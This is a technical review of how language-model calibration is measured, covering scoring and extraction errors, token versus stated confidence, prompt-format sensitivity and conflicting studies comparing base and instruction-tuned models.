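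*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that expert personas, by contrast, may make models overconfident. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. The paper did not study calibration, but if a model was already overconfident and its confidence stayed the same, a fall in accuracy of that size would raise ECE by almost 0.30.

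System prompts can also affect what a model learns about expressing confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with six different system prompts. The most successful prompt explained what different ranges of confidence meant, while very wordy explanations helped less. The score measured how faithfully the stated confidence reflected the model's own uncertainty, which can differ from how often the model is right. The experiment changed the prompt during training, so it doesn't show the effect of changing a finished model's system prompt.

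The evidence is weaker still for reasoning models. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues included some, but averaged their main results over all the models. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by asking instruction-tuned models for a brief rationale, and limited each response to 384 tokens. A model trained to reason at length before every answer could respond differently to the same instruction.

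## Errors introduced when answers are extracted and scored

A new prompt format can raise ECE even if the model's answers and confidence stay the same, because the scorer may be unable to parse the replies. It may then mark right answers as wrong or fail to extract the stated confidence.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, looked for such errors in five instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on five datasets. Three of the datasets are classification tasks: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and AG News (news topics). The other two are ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options.

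Each dataset had five prompts: a baseline, one with the instruction before the question, one with three solved examples, one with a different output format, and one with no explicit instruction. There were 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, with 500 questions in each. For every question, Karmakar and Chatterjee made separate requests for the answer, for a single token to measure token confidence, and for a stated confidence. They calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins.

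### A step-by-step prompt and a first-character scorer

On ARC-Challenge, the prompt that changed the output format told the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line. The scorer first checked whether the reply began with an option letter. Replies often began with "The", "Looking" or "First", so the scorer searched for a line that contained only a letter. The models had usually put the letter inside a sentence, so the scorer marked most replies wrong regardless of the answer.

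Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two repairs. One was to search the stored replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". The other was to add "Final answer:" to each reply and make the model generate one more letter, allowing only A, B, C or D.

| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Step by step, original scorer | Step by step, phrase search | Step by step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
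| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

With the original scorer, every model's accuracy was below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The phrase search recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy, and forcing the model to answer with a letter recovered 102.7%. The phrase search is better evidence of a scoring error because it only searches text the model had already written, whereas forcing a letter produces new output. The phrase search did worst on Qwen 2.5 7B, which sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the token limit.

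The paper reports accuracies for this test, not ECEs. As an illustration, suppose every answer had a confidence of 0.80 throughout:

| Prompt and scorer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other four prompts | 0.796 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| Step by step, original scorer | 0.142 | 0.658 | 0.55 |
| Step by step, phrase search | 0.755 | 0.045 | 0.19 |
| Step by step, forced letter | 0.808 | 0.008 | 0.16 |

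The original scorer would make an almost perfectly calibrated model look overconfident by 66 percentage points.

Repairing the scorer would not be enough to measure the calibration of token confidence with this prompt. The confidence comes from a single-token request, before the model has done any reasoning, while the repaired accuracy is based on the answer the model reaches afterwards. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that first-token confidence, raw or normalised, is not the probability of that final answer.

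A rule that reads only the first character of a reply can also record an answer the model didn't give. The options in MMLU-Pro run from A to J, so a reply that begins with "First" would count as option F.

A similar error may explain an extreme result in the wider sample of ten tuned models. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on SST-2 differed by 0.916 between its best and worst prompts, excluding the prompt with a different output format, so its lowest accuracy was at most 0.084. SST-2 has two labels, and a model that couldn't judge the reviews would score about 0.5, so the scorer probably failed to parse most of the replies. This model reasons before it answers, and the answer request allowed only 32 tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee treat the difference as sensitivity to the prompt and include it in their finding that larger models were not reliably more robust.

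### Raw and normalised confidence in the same tests

Karmakar and Chatterjee also calculated the ECE of token confidence twice, once with raw probabilities and once with normalised ones. The two ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.118 to 0.184. The median difference was 0.065, so a minority of large differences raised the average.

| Prompt | Average difference in ECE | Median | Largest | Share above 0.20 |
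|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.135 | 0.028 | 0.596 | 24% |
| Instruction first | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.502 | 4% |
| Three solved examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 0.655 | 52% |
| Different output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 0.825 | 24% |
| No instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 0.501 | 16% |

Normalising confidence made the largest difference for Mistral 7B on SST-2 with the different output format, where it reduced ECE from 0.891 to 0.066. Normalising never lowers a confidence, so the raw values must have been far below the model's accuracy. Most of the apparent miscalibration came from probability the model assigned to tokens that weren't valid labels.

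Normalising changes ECE by an average of 0.149, so two papers could report very different values of "token ECE" for the same output. Because this is an average of absolute differences, it doesn't show whether normalising usually raises or lowers ECE.

The result for solved examples is unexpected because He and colleagues found that examples raised the total probability of the answer letters in base models, which should bring raw and normalised confidence closer together. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that the models spread probability over letters from the examples. But the two confidences differ only when some probability falls outside the valid labels, and they don't establish why examples would increase that probability.

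### Stated confidences that the scorer can't read

The verbal parse rate is the share of responses from which the scorer can read a stated confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee's main confidence question asked for a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0. For Mistral 7B, the parse rate depended heavily on the prompt that had asked for the answer:

| Prompt | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
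|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.206 | 0.424 |
| Instruction first | 0.942 | 0.346 | 0.366 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Three solved examples | 0.940 | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.954 | 0.286 |
| No instruction | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.952 |

A parse rate of 0.002 means the scorer could read one response in 500. The average over the table is 0.66, but the scorer could read almost no responses to some prompts and almost all responses to others.

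The baseline prompt for ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro includes an instruction to answer with only the letter. Mistral may have kept following that instruction when the next message asked for a number, though the paper doesn't test this. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the baseline parse rates, to 0.776 on ARC-Challenge and 0.324 on SST-2, but all five rates remained below 0.80.

A low parse rate makes ECE unreliable because the responses that can be parsed may not be typical of all responses. For example, a model might state a number when it is sure but write a sentence when it is not. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore exclude combinations with a parse rate below 0.80 from their averages for verbalised confidence.

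Even at a threshold of 0.80, the missing responses can matter. If average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in the readable responses, the difference over all responses could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.28, depending on the other fifth. On MMLU-Pro, however, using a threshold of 0.70 or 0.90 instead changed each model's average overconfidence by at most 0.020.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats unreadable responses as missing at random. When it included them to check this assumption, its main result, the share of confidences at or above 95%, rose only from 91.7% to 92.7%. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) shows that responses aren't always missing at random. That study disturbed models' internal computation and asked them to report on it. Unreadable responses became more common as the disturbance increased, so the disturbed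 models lost more trials than the undisturbed ones.

A format can determine which models a study includes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a pilot with five attempts per template. Qwen2-VL-2B gave a readable answer and confidence every time with one template and never with two others. SmolVLM gave a readable confidence in only one of 15 attempts, so the study measured only that model's token probabilities.

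Changing the confidence format can also affect the answers. When *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* replaced a numerical scale with ten categories, measured accuracy fell from 59–76% to 0.2–4.2%. The paper attributes this drop to the prompt disrupting how the models answered. The ARC-Challenge test shows why researchers should check a drop this large with a second scorer.

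### Overconfidence under two wordings

On MMLU-Pro, all five models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested stated confidences far above their accuracy. The table includes only prompts with a parse rate of at least 0.80. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy, and the number of prompts in each average is in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, verbalised | Overconfidence, decimal | Overconfidence, percentage |
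|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.600 (3) | 0.316 (1) |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.608 (2) | 0.700 (3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.784 (3) | 0.770 (3) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.707 (2) | 0.702 (2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.673 (3) | 0.648 (3) |

The models were overconfident with both wordings, and four of the five averages changed by less than 0.10. Llama's average fell by almost half, but only one prompt had a high enough parse rate to be included with the percentage wording, so the change could come from the prompts that dropped out.

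Scoring errors are unlikely to explain overconfidence this large. With the decimal wording, the models' average stated confidence was between about 0.83 and 0.98, but their measured accuracy was below 0.30. Scoring errors could explain the whole gap only if the models' true accuracy were as high as their stated confidence.

The comparison with token confidence is less precise. The paper gives two different values for how far verbalised ECE exceeds token ECE (for Mistral, 0.582 and 0.490), although both are positive for every model. On the four easier datasets, the difference was usually near zero or negative, so the finding that stated confidence is worse calibrated on MMLU-Pro doesn't generalise to other tasks.

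A model can be overconfident overall under two prompt wordings but express doubt about different answers under each. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence expressed on a 0–100 scale, with five phrases, and through a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these formats were only −0.069 to 0.247, partly because 87% of the numerical confidences were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate.

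The model's decisions to pass contradicted its stated confidence more clearly. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering scored higher on average than passing when the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet the model passed on 26.8% of the questions for which it had stated a confidence of at least 90.

### Format repair mistaken for self-correction

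Karmakar and Chatterjee tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on English classification and multiple-choice questions, using one inference program (vLLM) on one type of graphics processor. Other software could produce different first-token probabilities. Each test had 500 questions, so chance can add a few hundredths to an ECE.

Extraction errors also occur in other setups. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a pattern-matching scorer failed to find an answer 1.3% of the time for Gemma 3 27B and 47.4% of the time for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. Larger models were sometimes harder to score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the failure rate was 4.9% for Apertus 8B and 21.2% for Apertus 70B.

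Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found that such failures can look like better reasoning. They asked models to review and revise their own answers, then split the change in accuracy into three parts:

- changes in questions where the scorer could read both answers
- gains where it could read only the revised answer
- losses where it could read only the original answer

Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on MMLU rose by 14.5 percentage points after the model revised its answers. Only 0.7 points came from questions where the scorer could extract both the original and the revised answer. Almost all the rest came from questions where the scorer couldn't extract the original answer, which made up a fifth of the test. If the model's confidence had stayed the same and been too high at every level, ECE would have fallen by 0.145, and a researcher could have reported that self-correction improved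 calibration.

The apparent effect of revision also depended on the prompts. In an early version, models sometimes copied a placeholder instead of filling in an answer, or ran out of tokens before reaching one. When Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts and repeated eight tests, the effect of revision on accuracy reversed in four of them. For Qwen3.5 2B on MMLU, a loss of 5.3 points became a gain of 8.0.

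When a model gives an unreadable answer and then a readable one, its underlying answer may also have changed. To check this, Chen and colleagues kept the models' reasoning and forced a validly formatted answer from each version of the response. In tests where at least 8% of the original answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change in readable answers. For Qwen3.5 9B on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Format therefore explains most of the apparent self-correction, but perhaps not all of it. Models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed many readable answers, usually for the worse, and the 4-billion-parameter model made a real gain of 3.0 points on TriviaQA.

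Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained between 8.0 and 27.5 points in five tests. None of the tests showed a net gain from readable answers. Chen and colleagues call these tests exploratory because the scorer couldn't read 22% to 49% of the original answers and the free service they used withdrew Hy3 before they finished.

They also found errors in how scorers recognise correct answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they regraded every question with two readable answers. On about 28% of these questions, an algebra program accepted an answer that their string-matching scorer had rejected, and the reverse never happened. The string-matching scorer therefore made accuracy about 0.28 too low, which would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of at least about 0.28. In another test, they reused a published prompt that asks for the answer between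 two "##" marks, but Qwen models also use "##" for headings, which caused extraction errors.

### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared standard scoring with scoring by a language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

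On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B with standard scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation.) Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

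Strict scoring rules do not always cause problems. When Hua and colleagues scored MATH answers with rules that recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were about as stable as with the judge.

Individual answers can also change between right and wrong while overall accuracy stays stable. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, with all 12 templates, but on GPQA only 52% did. The other GPQA questions changed between right and wrong even with human scoring, so some of the prompt sensitivity on GPQA comes from changes in the answers themselves rather than from scoring errors.

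The argument applies to calibration when the confidence comes from a separate source, such as a number the model states. A better scorer then corrects the accuracy without affecting the confidence, so it can't correct changes in confidence such as those Xia, Ulmer and colleagues measured when they reworded the confidence question.

Token confidence, by contrast, comes from the same probabilities as the standard multiple-choice scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, which picks the option with the highest log-likelihood. Gemma's accuracy swing from 0.25 to 0.90 under that scoring means that the template often changed which option had the highest probability. A judge removes this variation from accuracy, but it only marks answers right or wrong, so the variation in confidence remains. Hua and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their results suggest that token confidence may be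 very sensitive to the template.

Some of that sensitivity may come from reading the wrong token. Several of the templates ask for a sentence such as "The answer is B", so the letter is unlikely to come right after the prompt. Reading the probabilities where the letter belongs could remove this error, but not effects like that of the space before the letter, which changed ECE even when the prompt ended in "Answer:".

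Researchers also can't just combine a judge's accuracy with first-token confidence, because the two may refer to different answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often didn't match the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote out, and were more sensitive to the prompt format than the written answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were generally more accurate than the first-token answers on MMLU. If the most probable first token is B at 0.90 but the model then writes C as its answer, the judge marks C, while the 0.90 is the probability of B.

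Judges also make errors, which affect ECE and AUROC differently. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that scoring errors unrelated to confidence can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour one confidence method over another. ECE is more vulnerable because a judge that rejects correct answers at random lowers measured accuracy, which makes a calibrated model look overconfident.

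Scoring errors related to confidence can also distort AUROC comparisons. The probability of a whole answer falls with its length, and some word-overlap scorers also penalise long answers. A long correct answer can then get low confidence and be marked wrong, which makes the confidence look more informative than it is. Santilli and colleagues compared seven scoring methods with human judgments of 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed best. They warn that the problem could return if the same model judges the answers and forms part of the confidence method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that a judge's verdict can vary between runs, and that researchers could improve a chosen method's ranking by picking a favourable scorer.

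## Why studies disagree about base and instruction-tuned models

In most comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model is less well calibrated, but the size of the gap varies widely, and in some comparisons the tuned model is better calibrated. The studies differ in their prompts, readouts and metrics, and some results that seem to conflict are answers to different questions.

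### Where the claim came from

Much of the evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who used prompts with lettered options. Their result therefore applies to prompts that make a letter the likely next token.

Papers often cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) for the claim that further training makes calibration worse. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the report's before-and-after comparison with another prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues follow the report in measuring confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. They also cite Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues' *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which is about the calibration of an answer's meaning instead of its exact tokens.

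Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained the models themselves, so they could measure calibration as it changed. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model generated, or OpenAssistant, a similar set that volunteers wrote. Their MMLU prompt was plain text with five solved examples and began "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by the subject.

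ECE generally rose with tuning, and rose further with more passes (epochs) over the data. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because Alpaca's responses were too similar to one another, and in their plots of the responses' meanings, Alpaca's responses cluster more tightly than OpenAssistant's. Calibration changed in much the same way outside multiple-choice questions, when the models predicted a token in ordinary text or the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage.

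Two models were exceptions on MMLU. After one epoch, the model trained on OpenAssistant had a lower ECE than LLaMA, and so did a model trained on Alpaca with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Zhu and colleagues think the OpenAssistant model may have improved because it followed instructions better. A higher format probability would lower ECE if the confidences are raw, though five examples should already have brought that probability close to 1.

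Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that a second model rates highly, did not worsen calibration further. But He and colleagues found that confidence rose during preference training in both of their pipelines. The two results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for this stage and started from a model that fine-tuning had already made badly calibrated, so their result doesn't show that preference training is harmless to calibration in general.

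Newer models show the same pattern. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, plotted MMLU reliability diagrams that include every answer option. The tuned models were visibly overconfident, even though their developers had used different tuning data. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned several base models on one instruction dataset with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on tokens other than the correct one. This lowered calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, although it helped the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 much less than the 8B version. Some of the overconfidence therefore comes from the training target, which changing the prompt does not affect.

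### Verbalised confidence in tuned models

Tian and colleagues found that verbalised confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in tuned models. Later papers have interpreted their work differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list it among the studies that found that further training degrades calibration. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, describe it as arguing that calibration may survive tuning if confidence is measured the right way.

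The finding about verbalised confidence comes from comparing two readouts of the same tuned models. It shows which readout to use with such a model, but not whether the model was better calibrated before tuning. Zhu and colleagues add that outsiders couldn't examine how most of the models were trained, so the study can't show how training affects calibration.

To answer that question, researchers need to measure both token confidence and stated percentages in the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did in their three-way test. On identical plain-text prompts, tuning worsened calibration on both measures, raising average ECE by 0.131 for token confidence and by 0.156 for stated percentages.

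In the same test, the tuned models' stated percentages were much worse calibrated than their token confidence, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked models to rate different sets of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong, so a model that always replied "70%" would have an ECE of 0.45. Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's own guesses. If 70% of those were right, always replying "70%" would give an ECE of zero. Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared stated percentages with token confidence, and their results varied by task.

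### Whole answers, letters and a stricter metric

Oh and Hwang compared seven base models with their tuned versions, from OLMo 7B to Qwen2 72B, on MMLU and four other multiple-choice tests. They used zero-shot prompts in lm-evaluation-harness and read confidence in three ways:

- the sum of the model's scores for the tokens in each option's full text
- the lowest score among those tokens
- the score of the option's letter

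Oh and Hwang added the second readout because some options share most of their text. For example, four masses that differ only in an exponent can have similar summed scores, and the lowest score puts more weight on the difference. Scoring the letter avoids the overlap but needs a prompt that lists the options, so for tests that normally score the full text, they had to change the prompt as well as the readout.

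They measured ECE and static calibration error (SCE), which computes the error for each option separately. With the first readout, ECE fell after tuning in several cases, including OLMo 7B and Qwen2 72B on HellaSwag and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU, but SCE rose or barely changed in those cases.

With the second readout, SCE fell by 1.25% to 6.28% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two tests. With the letter readout, SCE rose for every model on every test. OLMo 7B always had the largest increase and Qwen2 72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this difference mainly to the data and algorithms the models' developers used for tuning.

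Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under stricter conditions. SCE has a real advantage because it covers the low probabilities that top-answer ECE leaves out. But they decided to focus on it after seeing that it rose consistently under the first readout. A metric chosen for that reason is more likely to show harm in later tests too, so the result is weaker than if they had fixed the metric in advance. Their main lettered result also combines a new readout with the stricter metric, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

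### Mixed results in intent classification

The clearest recent challenge to the claim comes from intent classification, the task of assigning a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to one of a fixed set of categories. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) measured the calibration of 41 models on 500 requests from MASSIVE, a voice-assistant dataset with 60 categories. The models included eight pairs of base and tuned versions.

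| Pair | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.234 | 0.342 | 0.074 | 0.124 | +0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.496 | 0.580 | 0.098 | 0.207 | +0.109 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.220 | 0.085 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.694 | 0.624 | 0.173 | 0.066 | −0.107 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.157 | 0.179 | +0.022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.604 | 0.438 | 0.380 | 0.448 | +0.068 |
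| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.396 | 0.329 | −0.067 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.171 | 0.249 | +0.078 |

ECE was higher after tuning in five pairs and lower in three. The increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so the average change was +0.002. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the effect of tuning is inconsistent rather than uniformly harmful.

Not all eight changes are reliable. The paper reports no significance tests for ECE, and with 500 requests, a change of 0.022 could easily be chance. It also gives two accuracies for the tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B model on MASSIVE, 0.580 and 0.469. The reductions for Qwen2.5 3B and 7B are large enough to need an explanation other than chance.

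Every model received the same plain-text prompt, without role markers. The prompt contained a list of the 60 labels and an instruction to answer with only the label, and it ended in "Label:". Differences in the template therefore can't explain the mixed results.

The readout is a more likely cause. The models wrote their answers freely, and Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the generated tokens. They did not divide this product by the total probability of the 60 valid labels, so it is a raw confidence that includes the format probability. It also tends to fall as labels get longer, which they acknowledge. Tuning can lower ECE on this readout just by making the expected kind of reply more likely, as in the invented example of a reversed ranking.

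The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. The base model was wrong on 31.2% of the requests, so overconfidence can't add more than 0.312 to its ECE, even if every confidence is 1. At least 0.084 of its ECE of 0.396 must therefore come from underconfidence. If the Qwen2.5 7B base model was also underconfident, its tuned version may have a lower ECE partly because it was less accurate. A fall in accuracy from 0.694 to 0.624, with no change in confidence, could have lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.103.

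Ganesh and colleagues didn't measure format probability, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the study shows that tuning can improve the raw confidence an application reads from a generated label, but not that the model became better at judging which label was correct.

Low accuracy can also make a base model look well calibrated. Pythia 1.4B had the lowest ECE of all 41 models, 0.032, because it answered only 3% of the requests correctly and gave its answers low confidence. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU, where larger Pythia models had lower ECEs even though their accuracy stayed close to chance.

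### Comparing the studies

Six studies that tested base and tuned versions of the same models differ in almost every step of the measurement:

| Study | Chat template for tuned models | Confidence read from | Normalised | Options counted | Calibration error after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Without, then in a conversation format | Answer letter | No | Chosen | Higher on average, lower on some zero-shot tasks |
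| Zhu and colleagues | None mentioned | Predicted token (a letter on MMLU) | Unclear | Chosen | Higher, except after one epoch in some runs |
| Oh and Hwang | None mentioned | Full text or letter | Unclear | Chosen for ECE, all for SCE | Mixed with full text, higher with letters and SCE |
| Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense | With | Answer letter | Yes | Chosen | Higher in all four pairs on MMLU |
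| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Without and with | Answer letter | Unclear | All, according to the paper | Higher in all six pairs |
| Ganesh and colleagues | None mentioned | Generated label | No | Chosen | Higher in five of eight pairs |

The studies mostly agree when they read confidence from the answer letter on MMLU. Most exceptions use confidence measures that also depend on the answer's format or length, such as He and colleagues' raw zero-shot confidences, Oh and Hwang's full-text scores and Ganesh and colleagues' generated labels. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this pattern doesn't establish that the choice of measure causes the disagreement.

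Whether a study used the chat template does not separate the results in the same way. Tuned models had higher calibration errors than base models both with and without the template, and the most mixed results come from a study that gave every model the same plain text.

### How one space changes the gap

The leading-space study allows a comparison of scored tokens with the same models, questions and metric. It includes four base models and their tuned versions. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense gave the base models plain text and the tuned ones a chat template with a system message instructing them to answer strictly in the form "Answer: X". The table shows how much higher the tuned model's ECE was than the base model's on MMLU, in percentage points.

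| Pair | Letter alone for both | Space and letter for both | Space for base only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.61 | 3.27 | 3.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.44 | 3.71 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.94 | 18.62 | 18.60 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 11.43 | 11.47 | 12.32 |
| Average | 7.11 | 9.27 | 9.34 |

The last column follows the convention in lm-evaluation-harness. The tuned model has the higher ECE in every cell, so the space does not change which model is better calibrated on MMLU.

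For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in ECE between the base and tuned models doubles when the scored token includes the space as well as the letter. The ratio of the tuned model's ECE to the base model's increases even more, from 1.6 to 7.5, because the base model's ECE is so low with the space.

The direction of the difference is less consistent on the study's other five datasets. The tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral have higher ECEs than the base versions on all five with either token. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, adding the space changes which model has the higher ECE on every dataset. On ARC Challenge, for example, the tuned model's ECE is 0.6 points higher than the base model's without the space and 0.9 points lower with it. The same kind of reversal occurs for Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag and OpenbookQA, while on ARC Easy its tuned version has the lower ECE with both tokens.

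These Llama gaps are at most 2.0 points, and some are probably due to chance. They still matter for the general claim because they come from normalised letter probabilities, the readout that shows the most consistent harm on MMLU. Tuning may have almost no effect on top-answer ECE for some models and tasks.

A change of layout can reverse the MMLU result too. The Llama 3.1 8B base model had an ECE of 6.82 when the prompt put the options before the question and the scored token had no space. The tuned model had an ECE of 3.77 with the standard layout and the space. Someone who took these two numbers from different papers would conclude that tuning had almost halved calibration error.

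That comparison would be unfair, because the unusual layout also reduced the base model's accuracy, and nobody tested the tuned model with it. With the space, the base model's ECE in this layout was 2.74, lower than the tuned model's. The ranking reverses only when the unusual layout is combined with the less suitable token.

### The same models in two papers

Three of the four pairs also appear in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' 2026 study, again with plain text for the base models and a chat template for the tuned ones. The MMLU results differ considerably:

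| Model | ECE in 2025, letter alone | ECE in 2025, space and letter | ECE in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.074 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.421 |

Both papers find that the tuned models are worse calibrated than the base models, but by different amounts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration gap between the base and tuned versions is 0.033 in the earlier paper (with the space) and 0.100 in the later one. For Gemma 3 4B, the gaps are 0.186 and 0.360.

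Several parts of the measurement changed between the papers:

- The 2025 study used all 14,042 test questions, while the 2026 study appears to have used 285.
- In the template, the 2025 study put its instructions in a system message that fixed the form of the answer. The 2026 study put a short instruction in the user's message.
- The 2025 study normalised the letter probabilities and calculated top-answer ECE. The 2026 paper describes all-options ECE, though its Brier scores suggest otherwise, and doesn't make clear whether it normalised.
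- The 2025 paper reports both versions of the scored token. The 2026 paper doesn't specify which one it used.

The smaller sample can explain much of the increase for the Llama base models, whose later ECEs are not far above the level expected from chance. It does not explain the wider gaps well, because chance adds less to the ECE of a badly calibrated model, so a small sample should tend to narrow the gap between base and tuned models.

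Normalisation can't easily explain the wider gaps either, because raw confidences would have made the overconfident tuned models look better calibrated. The different instructions are a plausible cause of the tuned models' results, but neither paper tests their effect separately.

The Gemma 3 4B base model's accuracy also differs, from 57.95% in the earlier study (with the space) to 49.47% in the later one. With 285 questions, a difference of 8.5 points is almost three standard errors, so the choice of prompt, token or questions probably contributed.

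### Native or identical formats

The 2025 study compared the models in their native formats, giving each model the kind of prompt its developers intended. Ganesh and colleagues instead gave both models an identical prompt.

Native formats are appropriate for questions about the systems people use. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that the public normally uses tuned models inside a chat template, so the models' calibration without one has little direct relevance to users. But a comparison in native formats can't show that training caused the difference, because the prompt changed as well. In the 2026 study, the template accounts for 17% of the average gap in token confidence between base and tuned models in their native formats.

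A model can also have more than one native format, because a prompt can use the chat template correctly with the answer in either the assistant's message or the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared tuned and base models using P(True), percentages and phrases. The tuned models had higher ECEs in all 18 comparisons when the answer was in the assistant's message, but lower ECEs in nine of the 18 when it was in the user's message.

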